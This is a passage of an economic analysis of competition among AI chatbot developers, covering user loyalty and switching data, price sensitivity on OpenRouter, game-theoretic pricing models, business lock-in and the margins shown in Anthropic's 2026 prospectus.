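Users' stated reasons suggest that the products differ in ways that matter to them. ChatGPT's users rated the importance of its interface at 4.06 and of its answer quality at 3.55, while Claude's users rated interface at 3.47 and answer quality at 3.80. Grok's users cared most about its content policy. These look like differences of taste, or horizontal differentiation. The performance ratings are less conclusive. Claude's lead over Gemini on technical tasks (4.00 to 3.19) is too large to attribute to chance, but its leads over ChatGPT and DeepSeek could be due to chance.

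Ratings of ChatGPT differed most by which chatbot people had tried first. Those who had started with ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, and those who had started with a rival gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that a person's first chatbot sets the standard for later ones. The gap could also arise because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it have probably stopped using it and so did not rate it, while people who started with Claude may keep ChatGPT as a backup. Of the 139 people who rated ChatGPT, 39 had started with a rival, but only 12 said they had switched to ChatGPT from another main chatbot, so most of the 39 had apparently not switched. Under either explanation, many of these users have a favourite chatbot.

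Awan and colleagues also asked the 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if its price rose by 25%, which would take a $20 plan to $25. Thirty would keep their plan, 15 would downgrade, 14 would switch to a competitor and 10 would stop using AI tools. If Claude and Gemini were the same product as ChatGPT, nearly all 69 should have switched to a rival that still charged $20. Of the 24 who would leave ChatGPT, 14 would go to a rival, a diversion ratio of about 58% to all rivals combined. About as many people would move to ChatGPT's own cheaper or free plans as to all its competitors together. The question was hypothetical, and people may find it easier to say they would cancel than to do it.

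### How typical are the enthusiasts?

People who answer surveys on AI forums are unusually keen on AI. In this sample, 79.5% used a chatbot daily or almost daily, and half were software developers or students. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* found that 8% of all US adults used AI at least six days a week in March 2026 and 19% in August. Edelman's sample, unlike this one, includes people who never use AI, but the gap is still large.

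The polling firm Ipsos runs a more representative survey with Epoch AI, drawing its panel from a random sample of home addresses. In three waves in March and April 2026, between 3.0% and 4.4% of US adults said they had used Claude in the past week. About a quarter of respondents to Awan and colleagues' survey had used it in the past six months. The longer period explains some of the difference, but Claude users are probably also heavily overrepresented on the forums.

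Using several chatbots also looks much rarer outside the forums. According to Apptopia, only 1.4% of ChatGPT's US app users also used Claude's app. The figure leaves out websites and other rivals, so it understates how many ChatGPT users have a second chatbot, but it is hard to reconcile with four out of five people using several. Most Americans who use ChatGPT may never have compared it with Claude, so their loyalty is weak evidence about whether the two are interchangeable.

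### Do subscribers stay?

Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, describes a working paper by Mark Egan of Harvard Business School and others, who analysed card transactions by 174 million consumers. In April 2026 about 2.9% of US consumers paid for at least one major AI service. Annual retention, the share of subscribers still paying a year later, was between 20% and 45% at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. At a steady rate, that means losing about 6% to 13% of remaining subscribers each month.

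The Harvard researchers found that consumers were much less loyal to any one provider than to AI itself, and that switching spiked around major model releases. They concluded that people increasingly regard ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as close substitutes. Low retention alone would not show this, since someone may cancel because they have no use for any chatbot. The spikes suggest that many subscribers switch to whichever chatbot they think is best at the time, so they see differences between the products but have no lasting attachment to any of them.

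Another set of card data makes customers look more loyal. In Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, 74% of paying ChatGPT customers were still paying after three quarters, while most other AI tools kept 20% to 40%. If ChatGPT's customers continued to leave at that rate, about 67% would remain after a year, well above the Harvard maximum of 45%. The two sources may differ in the periods they cover or in how they count customers who pause and return. The Harvard figures are the safer guide to 2026 because their date is known and they cover many more people.

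Retention on Claude's website has improved. According to Similarweb data that Rijo reported, the share of new users still returning after six months rose from 25% to 45%. Returning users made up 74% of the site's visitors in August 2026, up from 62% a year earlier. These figures include free users, so they don't contradict the Harvard data on subscribers.

The rise to 45% is weak evidence about the people who joined Claude in the spring of 2026. Similarweb's data end in August, so anyone with a six-month record must have joined by about February. Monthly visits rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April, so most new users probably joined too late to be counted. Earlier adopters tend to be more committed, and the figure could fall once later users are included.

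ChatGPT's users are the most habitual. They averaged 11.9 visits to its website a month in August 2026, compared with 8.6 for Claude's users, and Similarweb found that, of four leading assistants, ChatGPT's app had the highest share of monthly users returning on a given day. Rijo reports that Similarweb attributes this to most ChatGPT users having had the product since 2022 or 2023, and most Claude users only since 2026. People who return out of habit might be just as happy with a rival, so frequent visits are better evidence of switching costs than of a preference for ChatGPT's answers.

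### What developers do when switching is easy

Habit should matter less on OpenRouter, because a developer can try a new model within minutes and still go back to the old one. Fradkin compared the use of rival models before and after three releases in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its predecessor, fell at once, but use of DeepSeek, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly overtook comparable cheap models without reducing their use. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly, with no visible effect on its rivals.

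Fradkin took this as evidence of horizontal differentiation, because customers who wanted Claude moved to the next Claude model, while the Gemini models seemed to attract new uses.

Fradkin's method makes displacement hard to see, however, because he compared token counts while OpenRouter was growing quickly. Its traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion between January and April 2025. A model whose use stayed flat would have lost four-fifths of its share. Rivals may have missed out on many customers they would otherwise have won, even though their token counts did not fall.

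The same difficulty affects *Three Bets on AIs Future* (2026), which compares seven assistants using app-store data. According to a University of Maryland summary, major launches between May 2023 and December 2025 tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little evidence that leading models took business directly from each other. But when millions of people are trying chatbots for the first time, a company can lose potential customers to a rival and still grow.

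*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how quickly 358 model versions on OpenRouter lost their share of the platform's revenue between February 2024 and October 2026. A typical frontier model lost half of its share within 12 weeks of its first month on sale and had about 4% of it left after a year. Buyers left because better models had arrived, as the model itself had not changed and its price had rarely moved.

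To find out who gained, Zhang and colleagues used models at least 26 weeks old, with unchanged prices, as a baseline. The appeal of those models should not have changed, so a fall in their combined share measures how much stronger the competition has become. By this measure, newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the share that a frontier model lost in its first year, and newer models from its own developer took 10% to 14%.

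The calculation assumes that a new model takes business from existing models in proportion to their size. Claude's customers would then be as likely to move to a new Gemini as to a new Claude, which is part of what Fradkin doubted. When Zhang and colleagues let buyers favour newer models from the same developer, those models accounted for 36% of the decline and rivals for 79%. (The total exceeds 100% because the older model's own appeal offset part of the loss.) The plausible range for the developer's own models is 15% to 62%, so brand loyalty could be considerable. In Fradkin's Claude example, an extreme case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

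Zhang and colleagues also examined 277 apps that use OpenRouter. Older models declined almost entirely because apps replaced them with newer ones, not because the apps that relied on them lost traffic. A new frontier model typically entered an app's ten most-used models within about a week of reaching OpenRouter. The people who build and use these apps are clearly willing to switch, but they are switching to better models, so they are not treating the models as interchangeable.

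Users switch faster for some tasks than for others. The table shows how long a frontier model took to lose half its share of traffic in each kind of use.

| Use | Weeks to lose half its share |
|---|---|
| Programming | 9 |
| Science | 15 |
| Finance | 19 |
| Legal questions | 22 |
| Role-play | 29 |
| Translation | No decline |

Programmers gain most from a more capable model, because a small mistake can break a program, and they leave older models quickly. People who use a model for role-play may care more about its voice, which would explain why they left more slowly than their sensitivity to capability predicted. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that role-play apps take longer to adopt a model. For translation, older models may be good enough.

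### How much does price matter?

Developers' response to price is harder to measure, because companies rarely change the price of an existing model. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. In their data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was used about one and a half times as much.

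Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that demand responds little to price, but they compared different models rather than tracking what happened when one model's price changed. Expensive models are usually better, so their quality attracts customers whom the price would otherwise drive away. Zhang and colleagues controlled for capability and several other characteristics, and found that a 10% lower price was associated with about 7% more use, roughly ten times the earlier figure.

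Even that estimate is probably too low, and Zhang and colleagues warn that it does not measure the effect of a price change. If a developer could raise its price 10% and lose only 7% of its business, it would earn more money for less work, and it would keep raising the price until customers became more sensitive. Tests also miss some of what buyers value, and any unmeasured advantage of an expensive model makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Buyers on OpenRouter therefore probably respond to price, but many will pay much more for a model they consider better.

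Aubakirova and colleagues also found that some groups of users stay much longer than others. About 40% of developers who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active after five months, a substantially higher share than among those who started later. The researchers call this the "glass slipper" effect. A developer whose problem no earlier model could solve builds a system around the first model that can, and has little reason to rebuild it when other models catch up.

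This account of loyalty is plausible, but 40% retention means that even in these groups, most users had left, and the measure counts anyone who returned during a month, however little they used the model. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a few months later, which was a less common pattern. Aubakirova and colleagues think these people had tried the alternatives and found that DeepSeek suited them best.

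### Attachment and values

Some people become attached to a model for reasons that capability tests do not measure. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, with the more capable GPT-5. Many users objected, often because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and campaigned online to get it back. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

The campaign is unusually clean evidence of horizontal differentiation. The company, app and subscription price stayed the same when the model changed, so the objectors must have cared about the model itself. Even two models from one company can be poor substitutes. But a campaign attracts the people who care most, and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this one is weak evidence of how common such attachment is.

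People can also choose a chatbot because of how its maker behaves. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its technology to the Pentagon, after Anthropic had refused terms it considered unsafe. According to a TechCrunch story republished by BusinessGhana, uninstalls of ChatGPT spiked immediately after the announcement. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for this reason may think its answers are as good as Claude's but still care which company they use.

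The effect on the whole market is less clear. OpenAI was still gaining paying subscribers rapidly after the agreement, according to card data from the research firm Indagari cited in the same story. In the Epoch AI survey, weekly use of Claude rose from 3.0% of US adults in early March to 4.4% ten days later and was 4.3% in April. Only 50 to 90 people in each wave had used Claude. The rise just passes the usual test for statistical significance, but would fail it after a correction for testing ten services at once. Epoch AI did not ask why people chose a service and does not attribute the rise to any event.

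Claude also kept growing long after the protest. Its paying consumers increased by 75% between January and June, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026), which also used Indagari's data. Claude Code and Claude Cowork were attracting subscribers in the same months. The protest probably brought some people to Claude, but these data don't show how many would have come anyway.

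### Why use several chatbots?

People might use more than one chatbot, known as multihoming, whether the chatbots are interchangeable or specialised. For example, two people might each send 100 requests a month, half about programming and half about writing.

| | Programming, Claude | Programming, ChatGPT | Writing, Claude | Writing, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no difference | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
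| Specialises | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

Two people might each send 50 requests to Claude and 50 to ChatGPT, one using them interchangeably and the other preferring Claude for programming. If Claude became more expensive, the first person could drop it and lose nothing, while the second would lose their preferred programming tool. A survey that counts chatbots would record the same answer for both. A third person may prefer Claude for everything but turn to Gemini after reaching Claude's usage limit, in which case their multihoming (using more than one chatbot) reflects the limit as much as the products.

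Counting the products used by a group causes a further problem. *Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of business leaders, recruited through the mailing list of a Harvard research institute. Of the 281 who answered the question about models, 80.4% said their organisation used several and 38.4% said it used four or more. The share using several was 91% in technology and 69% in manufacturing. Asoni and colleagues see the use of several models as a deliberate way to avoid dependence on one supplier.

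The marketing department in such an organisation might use only ChatGPT, though, and the programmers only Claude, so the organisation would use several models even if nobody in it used more than one. The survey also had a 0.5% response rate, and people interested in AI were presumably more likely to reply. Asoni and colleagues disclose that Farronato joined an Anthropic advisory council after they had collected the data, and that the other three had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. Their interpretation, that customers are keeping the market open, suits those companies.

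Fradkin's evidence of multihoming has the same weakness. He found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model in both Cline and Roo Code, two apps for programmers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was second. This shows that programmers as a group did not agree on one best model, but it doesn't show whether individuals used both models or always chose the same one.

In the survey by Awan and colleagues, Claude users who used more chatbots were less satisfied with Claude (rank correlation −0.39). Some of these users may have been looking for a replacement, since people who used several specialised tools would have no obvious reason to like each one less. The result comes from 45 people, and the researchers found no clear pattern among ChatGPT or Gemini users.

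Subscriptions are better evidence because a second one costs money. The Harvard researchers found that paying for more than one service was common but had declined as the leading models became more capable. Better models may have removed the need for a second chatbot that did something the first could not, which would be a sign of convergence. However, free plans have also become more generous, and card statements don't show whether someone who cancels a Gemini subscription still uses the free version.

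Tracking the same people over time can help show whether they treat the chatbots as interchangeable. YipitData uses email receipts to track whether ChatGPT subscribers who add Claude keep both. People who pay for both for a year probably value the differences between them, while those who cancel one after a month or two were probably comparing them. YipitData may miss some ChatGPT cancellations, which would make subscribers look more loyal than they are, and its data can't show that Claude caused anyone to leave.

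The most useful data would be requests sorted by task and linked to individual users across companies. If people sent the same mix of tasks to each chatbot, they would be treating them as interchangeable. An outage would be an even better test because it removes one product without warning and for reasons unrelated to its quality. If ChatGPT failed for an afternoon and its users took all their work to Gemini, the two would be close substitutes. If they asked Gemini for recipes but waited for ChatGPT to return before continuing a report, the two would be substitutes for only some tasks. OpenAI and Google each see only the activity on their own chatbot, so the test would need volunteers who share their activity on both.

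## Does similarity push prices down, and how do developers escape it?

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand argued in 1883 that two sellers of an identical product would undercut each other until neither made a profit. Suppose that two developers sell the same model and that demand for it is

$$P = 10 - Q,$$

where *P* is the price in dollars and *Q* is the number of units customers buy at that price. Each unit costs the developers $1 to supply. If both charge $4, customers buy 6 units and each developer sells 3. A developer that drops to $3.99 wins all the customers, so it doubles its sales by giving up a cent per unit. Its rival then drops to $3.98, and the cuts end only at $1, where neither earns anything.

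Economists call this the Bertrand paradox, because two sellers are enough to produce a result most people would expect only from hundreds. The result requires sellers with equal costs and buyers who switch to the lowest price at once. Differences in taste, as on Hotelling's street, weaken it. Each developer must also have enough computers to serve everybody, and AI developers often don't.

### When computing capacity is limited

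In 1983 the economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman worked out what happens when firms must build capacity before they compete on price. In the simplest version, the $1 is the cost of building enough capacity for one unit, and using that capacity costs nothing. Each developer decides how much to build, and then both set prices, with no chance to add more capacity.

With the same demand as before, each developer builds 3 units and both charge $4. Undercutting no longer pays, because a developer already sells all 3 of its units and would get less for each. Raising the price doesn't pay either. At $5, customers the cheaper rival couldn't serve would buy only 2 units, bringing in $10 instead of $12. A developer also wouldn't gain by building more or fewer units while its rival builds 3. Its profit would fall from $9 to $8 with 2 units, and to a little over $8 with 4.

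| Situation | Units sold | Price | Profit of each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price competition without capacity limits | 9 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Capacity first, then prices | 6 | $4.00 | $9.00 |
| Both hold the monopoly price | 4.5 | $5.50 | about $10.13 |

Two identical products can therefore sell for four times their cost. The price also once again depends on the number of sellers. It would be $3.25 with three developers and about $1.82 with ten.

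In the same model, if each developer had built 10 units, either could serve every customer, and the price would fall towards zero because capacity costs nothing to use once it is built. Each developer would lose the $10 it spent on building.

AI developers buy computing in roughly this order. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, note that Anthropic contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so most of its near-term costs are fixed. They compare the company to an airline that pays for its leased planes from delivery, whether or not the seats are full. The fit is imperfect because a developer that runs short can rent more computers at short notice, though at a much higher price.

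### Could similar developers keep prices high together?

The last row of the table needs neither a contract nor a secret meeting. Each developer could simply charge $5.50 for as long as the other does, and go back to $1 for good if the other cuts its price. A developer that undercuts would take nearly all the profit once and nothing afterwards. If *n* equal developers share a total profit of Π in each period, holding the price is worthwhile when

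$$\frac{\Pi}{n}\left(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots\right)=\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)}\ \ge\ \Pi, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge 1-\frac{1}{n}.$$

The discount factor δ is the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. Two developers need a δ of at least 0.5, three need at least 0.67, and ten need at least 0.9.

The condition is harder to meet than interest rates alone suggest, because a developer must also allow for the chance that it will have no business left to protect. At ordinary interest rates, a dollar next month is worth more than 99 cents today. But if each of three leaders thought it had only a 60% chance of still being one when prices next came up, none would give up a sale today for future profits. The top position changed hands several times in 2026, which makes coordination harder, though rapid growth makes it easier by increasing the future profit to protect. Even where the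 condition holds, a price of $1 is as stable as a high one.

Three rivals have charged the same $20 subscription price for years. They may have coordinated, or the followers may have copied ChatGPT's price to avoid looking expensive or second-rate, and it is hard to tell which from outside. Cheaper plans from OpenAI and Google, and repeated changes in usage limits, suggest that the companies do compete for subscribers.

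### The commodity trap

In *Up the Stack*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, a fellow at Princeton and the think tank New America, apply Bertrand's argument to AI. They expect competition to push the price of inference (running a model to answer requests) towards the cost of producing each extra token, which would leave little lasting profit from selling access to models.

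Narayanan and Kapur think AI fits the conditions of the paradox unusually well. At least three developers make models that behave and perform much alike, and customers can see this on hundreds of benchmarks. The developers spend similar amounts on training and inference. Railways had local monopolies, but an AI developer can serve almost the whole market from its data centres. Software developers can easily switch providers by using routing tools. Narayanan and Kapur also consider collusion highly unlikely because developers of slightly weaker models compete fiercely.

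They also looked at six industries that needed huge infrastructure investments: railways, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip manufacturing and aviation. The companies that built the infrastructure mostly failed to keep the value they created. In the late 1990s, telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed and investors lost about $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit. The exceptions are cloud companies, which made it hard for customers to leave, and TSMC, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar instead blames regulation for the low profits of railways, electricity and telecoms. If he is right, the precedents matter less for AI, which governments regulate far more lightly.

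One of their calculations is too pessimistic. They assume a net margin of 5% and an investment of $4 trillion to $8 trillion to recover over five years, and conclude that AI companies would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in revenue a year. But net margin is what remains after subtracting all costs, including the annual cost of data centres, so requiring it to pay for the data centres counts them twice. Spread over five years, the investment comes to $0.8 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, and revenue has to cover that plus running costs and a return for investors. That is still an enormous amount, but much less than a quarter of the world economy.

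The claim that models are nearly undifferentiated is also stronger than the evidence. The three leaders were within 4 points of each other on one index in November 2026, but they led on different tests, and buyers on OpenRouter pay much more for models they think are better. The evidence better supports Narayanan and Kapur's claim that a growing share of uses doesn't need the best model. Frontier models' share of tokens fell in the autumn of 2026, as one would expect if many customers had noticed this.

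### Moving up the stack

Narayanan and Kapur see two ways to escape low margins. A developer could gain a near-monopoly, which they think unlikely, or sell products built on top of its models. They call the second route moving "up the stack", which runs from chips, data centres and models at the bottom to complete services at the top. ChatGPT and Claude Code are one step above the API. Assistants that draw on a company's documents are further up, and agents sold as "digital workers" are at the top. They think Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, may be the first such agent from a major AI company.

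Developers benefit from these products because customers find them harder to leave. For example, an accounting firm that has used one assistant for two years might have stored in it the firm's instructions, an index of its client files and the steps it follows at the end of each tax year. A rival's model might answer tax questions equally well, but the firm would have to set all of this up again.

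Contracts can also keep customers from leaving, for example by committing them to a minimum spend over several years. Bundles make rivals look expensive, because an assistant inside Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace appears to cost nothing extra. Habit also keeps customers, as employees learn the quirks of one product and may forget how to do the work without it. Buyers can't easily judge the quality of some work, such as advice or writing, even afterwards. Narayanan and Kapur expect them to rely on reputation in these cases, as they do with lawyers, and so to switch slowly even when switching is easy.

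Narayanan and Kapur acknowledge weaknesses in each strategy. Much of the data that would tie a company to its AI supplier sits in other firms' systems, such as Salesforce and SAP. Before signing, large buyers will demand the right to take their work elsewhere. OpenAI's marketplace for customised chatbots, the GPT store, did not tie developers to ChatGPT. Only Google and Microsoft can bundle AI with office software that companies already pay for. Charging for results instead of tokens invites cheating. If a developer earned a fee for each customer complaint it resolved, it could close complaints without solving them, and its client could combine several complaints into one to pay fewer fees.

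Narayanan and Kapur also discuss people who disagree with them. SemiAnalysis argues that scarce computing power will let developers keep high gross margins (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers), which is close to the Kreps and Scheinkman result. Narayanan and Kapur reply that the scarcity is temporary. Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo expect the profits to go to hardware suppliers and to the firms that put AI to work inside companies, leaving little for the developers. Narayanan and Kapur mostly agree about models but think developers can become those firms. Nathan Lambert predicts that developers will let their API businesses decay to protect more profitable products, which would leave most ordinary uses to open-weight models.

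### What has happened to API prices?

The best way to measure price competition is to track the price of the cheapest model at a fixed level of quality. Anthropic's prices allow a rough version of this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens in early 2025. Sacra, an investment research firm, lists its successor, Sonnet 5.5, at $2 for input and $10 for output. The newer model is much better, so the price of matching the older one must have fallen by more than a third. The cost of a finished task may have fallen less, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer.

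Prices also differ within Anthropic's range. Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, and Fable 5.1 costs five times as much. If customers saw no difference between strong models, few would pay the top price.

Companies can cut prices without changing their headline prices. According to the news site Forkast, Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026, but Anthropic cut the price of cache reads from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. A cache read is a discounted charge for text the model has already processed. If an agent reread a 100,000-token file at each of 50 steps and wrote 40,000 tokens in total, its cache reads would cost $1.25 instead of $5, while its output would still cost $2.

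| Charge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First reading of the file | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Rereading it 50 times | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| Output | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Total | $8.00 | $4.25 |

The job costs nearly half as much, even though both headline prices are the same. Someone who asked the same model a single question would save nothing.

Failures also distort price comparisons. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) argues that the price per token is almost useless for predicting the cost of a task, because agents reread their context and retry when they fail. On Artificial Analysis' scientific tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 13%. If Astra cost $1 per attempt and Flash 10 cents, and further attempts succeeded at the same rates, each success would cost $1.59 with Astra and 77 cents with Flash. If a person also had to spend $1 worth of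 time checking each attempt, Flash would become the more expensive model, at about $8.46 per success against $3.17 for Astra.

Cheap rivals therefore put the most pressure on prices for work that is easy or easy to check. Muse Ember, the cheapest model at its level on the Artificial Analysis index, directly threatens Claude Haiku 5.5, which has the same score. It probably did little to limit what Anthropic could charge for Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 29 points higher. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also competes at Muse Ember's level on its low-effort setting.

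*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports on Anthropic's prospectus, the document that companies must publish before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic says that cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without those reductions, third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion would have been about 3.5% higher. If prices kept falling at that rate for a year, they would drop by about 13%. Tunguz reported a much larger fall of 41% in average prices for part of 2026, partly because that figure includes customers who moved to smaller models.

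OpenAI has cut its API prices aggressively, according to Sacra. One of its cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens in mid-August, when Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Token rankings favour cheap models, so this is weak evidence about revenue. But some customers were considering cheaper suppliers. Matt Rogers of Mill told Axios in June that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the following quarter, so any such switching had not yet stopped its growth.

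### What Anthropic's accounts show about margins

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, as Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, which gives

$$\frac{16.3-2.4}{16.3}\approx 85\%$$

as its gross margin. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, used the same figure. Customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them, which is very far from Bertrand's prediction.

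Before the filing, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated a gross margin of only about 44%. Much of the gap may come from which computing costs are counted. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the half-year, of which at most $2.4 billion went on serving customers and most of the rest presumably went on research and training. Subtracting all computing costs from second-quarter revenue leaves 52% of it, which is much closer to PitchBook's estimate.

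| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72 cents | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48 cents | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58 cents | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic's margins have improved greatly since early 2025. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that the company spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. He expects OpenAI, which can now see Anthropic's margins, to set its prices with them in mind. Undercutting begins this way, and a high margin gives rivals more reason to do it.

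The third-quarter loss is poor evidence of a price war. It includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without it, Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion, or 8 cents on each dollar of revenue, the same as in the quarter before. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes that charge and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. Nolan reports that the main cause was expensive short-term computing.

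Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments that quarter, about half of its total. Demand was so high that it rented computers at well above its usual cost, which it could do only because customers paid enough to cover the expense. This supports SemiAnalysis' view that scarcity holds prices up. It also means that the 85% margin exaggerates how far prices exceed the cost of serving one more customer, because a company that is renting extra computers serves that customer at the short-term price, which is higher than its average cost.

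The scarcity may not last. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to computing and other purchases, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). About $70 billion of that is due within a year, some 1.8 times what it was spending on computing in the third quarter. If its rivals are expanding at a similar rate and demand grows more slowly than they expect, the industry will move from the $4 example towards the one in which both developers overbuilt. Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in computing deals it listed in October, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026).

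High gross margins can also coexist with fierce competition if the competition is in research. Anthropic kept about $13.9 billion in the first half of 2026 after paying to serve its customers, but its adjusted operating profit was only $1.6 billion. It spent most of the difference on developing models and winning customers. As long as models keep improving quickly, rivals have less need to compete on price. Narayanan and Kapur's forecast applies to a period after progress has slowed, so today's margins do not refute it.

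Most of the money developers spend on computing goes to other companies, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo would expect. Computing and infrastructure cost Anthropic 57% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. OpenAI's position in 2025 was much worse. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's revenue that year at $13.1 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. But 2025 was a year of rapid growth, and Anthropic's figures show how quickly the ratio can improve.

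Anthropic's accounts are weak evidence of whether OpenAI and Google earn similar margins. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that even Anthropic's prospectus omits the number of tokens sold and the revenue and cost per token. Oil producers in the United States have to publish the equivalent figures for each barrel. Without the token figures, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its margin rose because prices held up or because serving each token became cheaper.

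### Are business customers locked in?

When customers can easily leave, prices stay down even if few of them do. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that many contracts let customers reduce or stop their use with little or no notice. Its five largest customers, which provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, are also large enough to bargain.

Anthropic is trying to change this. Kahn reports that it increasingly offers businesses lower token prices in exchange for multi-year contracts that set a minimum spend and can't be cancelled. Progress so far looks modest. Contracted revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned grew 28%, from $10.8 billion in June to $13.8 billion in September, while quarterly revenue grew 47%. The June total equaled about 12 weeks of that quarter's sales, and the September total fewer than 11. Accounting rules allow companies to leave short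 contracts out of this figure, so the true total may be higher.

Other numbers make the customers look more committed than they are. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, so customers from a year earlier, including those who had left, were now spending nine times as much in total. But a business could increase its spending on Claude ninefold and still give most of its new work to OpenAI. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* treats a doubling in the number of customers spending over $1 million a year as a sign of pricing power and stickiness. That number kept growing, to more than 1,900 by September. This growth shows that businesses want Claude, but not what they would do if the price rose.

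Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new releases change which is better. It also cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. A developer that sells its own applications can therefore lose some of its API customers, who can leave easily because the models are similar. The move raises its revenue only if the new applications earn more than it loses in API sales.

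Fideres, an economic consultancy, expects lock-in to develop around the model, through connectors, customised agents and trained staff, as it did with SAP's business software. Once a company has built its operations around one supplier, a rival must be dramatically better to be worth switching to. But Fideres also suggests that AI might reduce this lock-in by converting one supplier's workflows and settings into another's. A coding agent that can rewrite a connector in an afternoon removes some of the work of leaving any supplier, including the one that sells the agent. Common standards also make switching easier. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data, and other companies' models can use it.

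Prices for the higher layers are still low. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour to run an agent on its managed service, plus the price of the tokens. Eight hours cost $0.64, about the same as 13,000 output tokens from Fable 5.1. At that price, Anthropic earns nearly all its money from the model. The service may be more valuable for keeping customers, since an agent that depends on Anthropic's tools and permissions is harder to move to a competitor than a single request.

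Customers can be locked in even when models are identical, and low prices today don't rule it out. Suppose any developer would spend $100 a year to serve a company, and the company would spend $30 to switch developers. In the second year, the company's current developer can charge up to $130 before the company would gain by leaving. Developers know this, so they compete for the company by offering the first year for as little as $70. Over two years the company pays $200, as it would have without lock-in, but its developer loses money in the first year and earns it back in the second. Discounts for signing a multi-year contract follow the same pattern.

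The company does worse if it underestimates the $30, or if its switching cost grows to $60 while it stays. A newcomer with an equally good model also has to offer $30 off to win the company over, so similarity can protect a leader, because better quality is not there to justify the cost of moving. So far, Anthropic's short contracts and its customers' habit of shifting work to rivals suggest that switching costs remain low for much of its business. Most of its large contracts must be recent, given how fast it has grown, and its renewal prices will be a better measure of lock-in than its current discounts.

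## What do users lose when the available chatbots are alike?

Similar chatbots have advantages for users. Someone who knows how to write a request for ChatGPT can write one for Gemini, and a cheap rival limits what OpenAI or Google can charge. Users also have a fallback when one product is unavailable. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, subscribers could switch to a strong model from another company until it came back.

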